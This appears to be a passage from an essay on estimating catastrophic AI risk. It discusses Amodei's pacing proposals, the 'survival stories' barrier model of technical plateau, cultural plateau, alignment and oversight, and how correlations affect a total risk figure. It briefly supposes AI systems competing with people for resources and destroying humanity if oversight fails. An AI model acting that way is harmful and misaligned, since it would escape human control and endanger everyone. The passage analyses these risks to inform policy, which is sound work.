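Amodei argues for slower development mainly to give alignment research more time. The effect of slower development on power concentration is much less certain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

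Amodei's November proposals partly answer this by giving the decisions to a government agency. He also wants a defined procedure, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret choices. Parekh thinks this would be close to requiring a licence to train AI. An agency with that much authority could restrain an overly powerful company, but it raises the danger, described earlier, of power passing to officials. A measure that affects all four types of risk therefore may not reduce every one of them.

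### Survival stories

Lists of separate risks also leave out whatever nobody has thought of, so an estimate that adds up the four types counts an unknown fifth as zero. An entry called "other" would make room for unknown risks, but nobody can trace the steps of an unknown scenario or design a test for it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid some of this difficulty by asking how humanity could survive instead of how it could die. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. At least one premise must be false if humanity is to survive. They identify four main ways this could happen:

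1. *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
4. *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each is a barrier, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

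P(destruction) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

The table gives some of the paper's examples. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a barrier holds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
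| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's estimate of the chance that each barrier holds is nine times the pessimist's, which makes the optimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. Moderate disagreements about each barrier can therefore explain very large differences in p(doom).

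Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5%, because each barrier faces serious problems. For example, rival companies and states have strong reasons to resist a ban, and AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources. Oversight has to work for a very long time, and even a 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year means about a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 years. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of holding, alignment and oversight must together succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total chance of destruction at or below 5%.

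The method makes optimists explain what they expect to save humanity, and it doesn't require a list of every way humanity could die. It does need to include every way humanity could survive, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others, which would lower the estimate of the risk if included. The estimate also depends heavily on the second premise, that a sufficiently powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something stops it, which many sceptics reject.

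The total also covers less than it seems to. In the paper, destruction means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This leaves out a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives, and it might leave out a dictator with perfectly obedient AI. The total also has little to do with a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, or with a pandemic that kills 2 million people before humanity recovers. The method estimates one very severe outcome, and a government that used it to measure all catastrophic AI risk would miss most of the cases compared here.

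Cappelen and colleagues also argue that people can't decide what to do from the total risk alone. Those who rely on alignment might invest in shaping AI systems' goals and in treating the systems well, while those who rely on oversight would invest in monitoring. These strategies can conflict. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity would therefore want to build support for one when accidents happen, as well as try to prevent them. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident also prevents its harm.

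### Why a total needs correlations

Adding up the four types requires knowing how often they occur together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening in some period. The chance of at least one depends on how they are related:

| Relationship | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 4 × 10% | 40% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.9⁴ | about 34% |
| Always occur together | 10% | 10% |

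The expected number of catastrophes is 0.4 in every row. If all four always occur together, there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of four. A country that could cope with one catastrophe at a time might prefer a 40% chance of one to a 10% chance of four at once.

Real risks probably fall between these cases, because they share causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of four risks has an 18% chance of occurring if it is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. Each risk's average chance is still 10%. If nothing else connects them, the chance of at least one occurring is 31%, slightly lower than the 34% for independent risks, but the chance of two or more is nearly 8%, up from about 5%.

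The 2026 expert survey did not ask how the risks are related, so nobody can calculate a useful total from it. Its experts gave 18 risks a probability of 10% or more. If each probability were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one risk occurring would be 10% if they always occurred together and about 85% if they were independent.

Estimating the total risk is still useful because assessing each category separately can lead people to underestimate the combined risk. If a regulator acted only on risks above 15%, it would ignore all four of the 10% risks, even though the chance of at least one occurring could be as high as 40%.

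The same arithmetic helps to compare measures. If the four risks are independent, a shared measure that halves all of them lowers the total from 34% to about 19%, while a specialised measure that eliminates one of them lowers it only to 27%. But if the shared measure halves three of the risks and doubles the risk of power concentration to 20%, the total is about 31%, and the specialised measure is better. Anyone proposing a shared measure therefore has to check its effect on each type of risk separately.

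### Positions in between

Many proposals already combine the two approaches. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November plan also has one legal regime with a separate test for each danger. Automated research differs from the other items on the June list because it is a shared cause of several catastrophes rather than a catastrophe itself.

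For most decisions, companies and regulators can treat catastrophic AI risk as one category when they consider causes and as several when they consider evidence and responses. They can consider the types together when deciding how fast to develop AI, how to protect its parameters and how much evaluators may see, because these decisions affect several types at once. They need separate categories when they choose tests, interpret results and add safeguards. A company should not need proof that agents are escaping before it filters dangerous biological advice, and it should still monitor its agents after a good result in biology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a similar position. It accepts that the routes to catastrophe interact, but denies that this justifies "collapsing them into one universal risk equation".

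Dividing the risks into misuse and misalignment, as Swoboda and colleagues do, helps people decide whom or what to guard against, such as when choosing between customer checks and containment. Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is more useful for deciding who should monitor the risks. The barriers in the survival stories are useful to people who fund research over decades, because they can ask which barrier is weakest and how much money it would take to strengthen it.

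A single estimate of total catastrophic AI risk is most useful for decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether a legislature should slow development or how much a country should spend on safety. The estimate should be given with a defined outcome, a date, an assumed policy and an estimate of how the risks are correlated. Even then, a legislature would need to consider power concentration separately before acting, because an agency it created to reduce the total risk could itself concentrate power.
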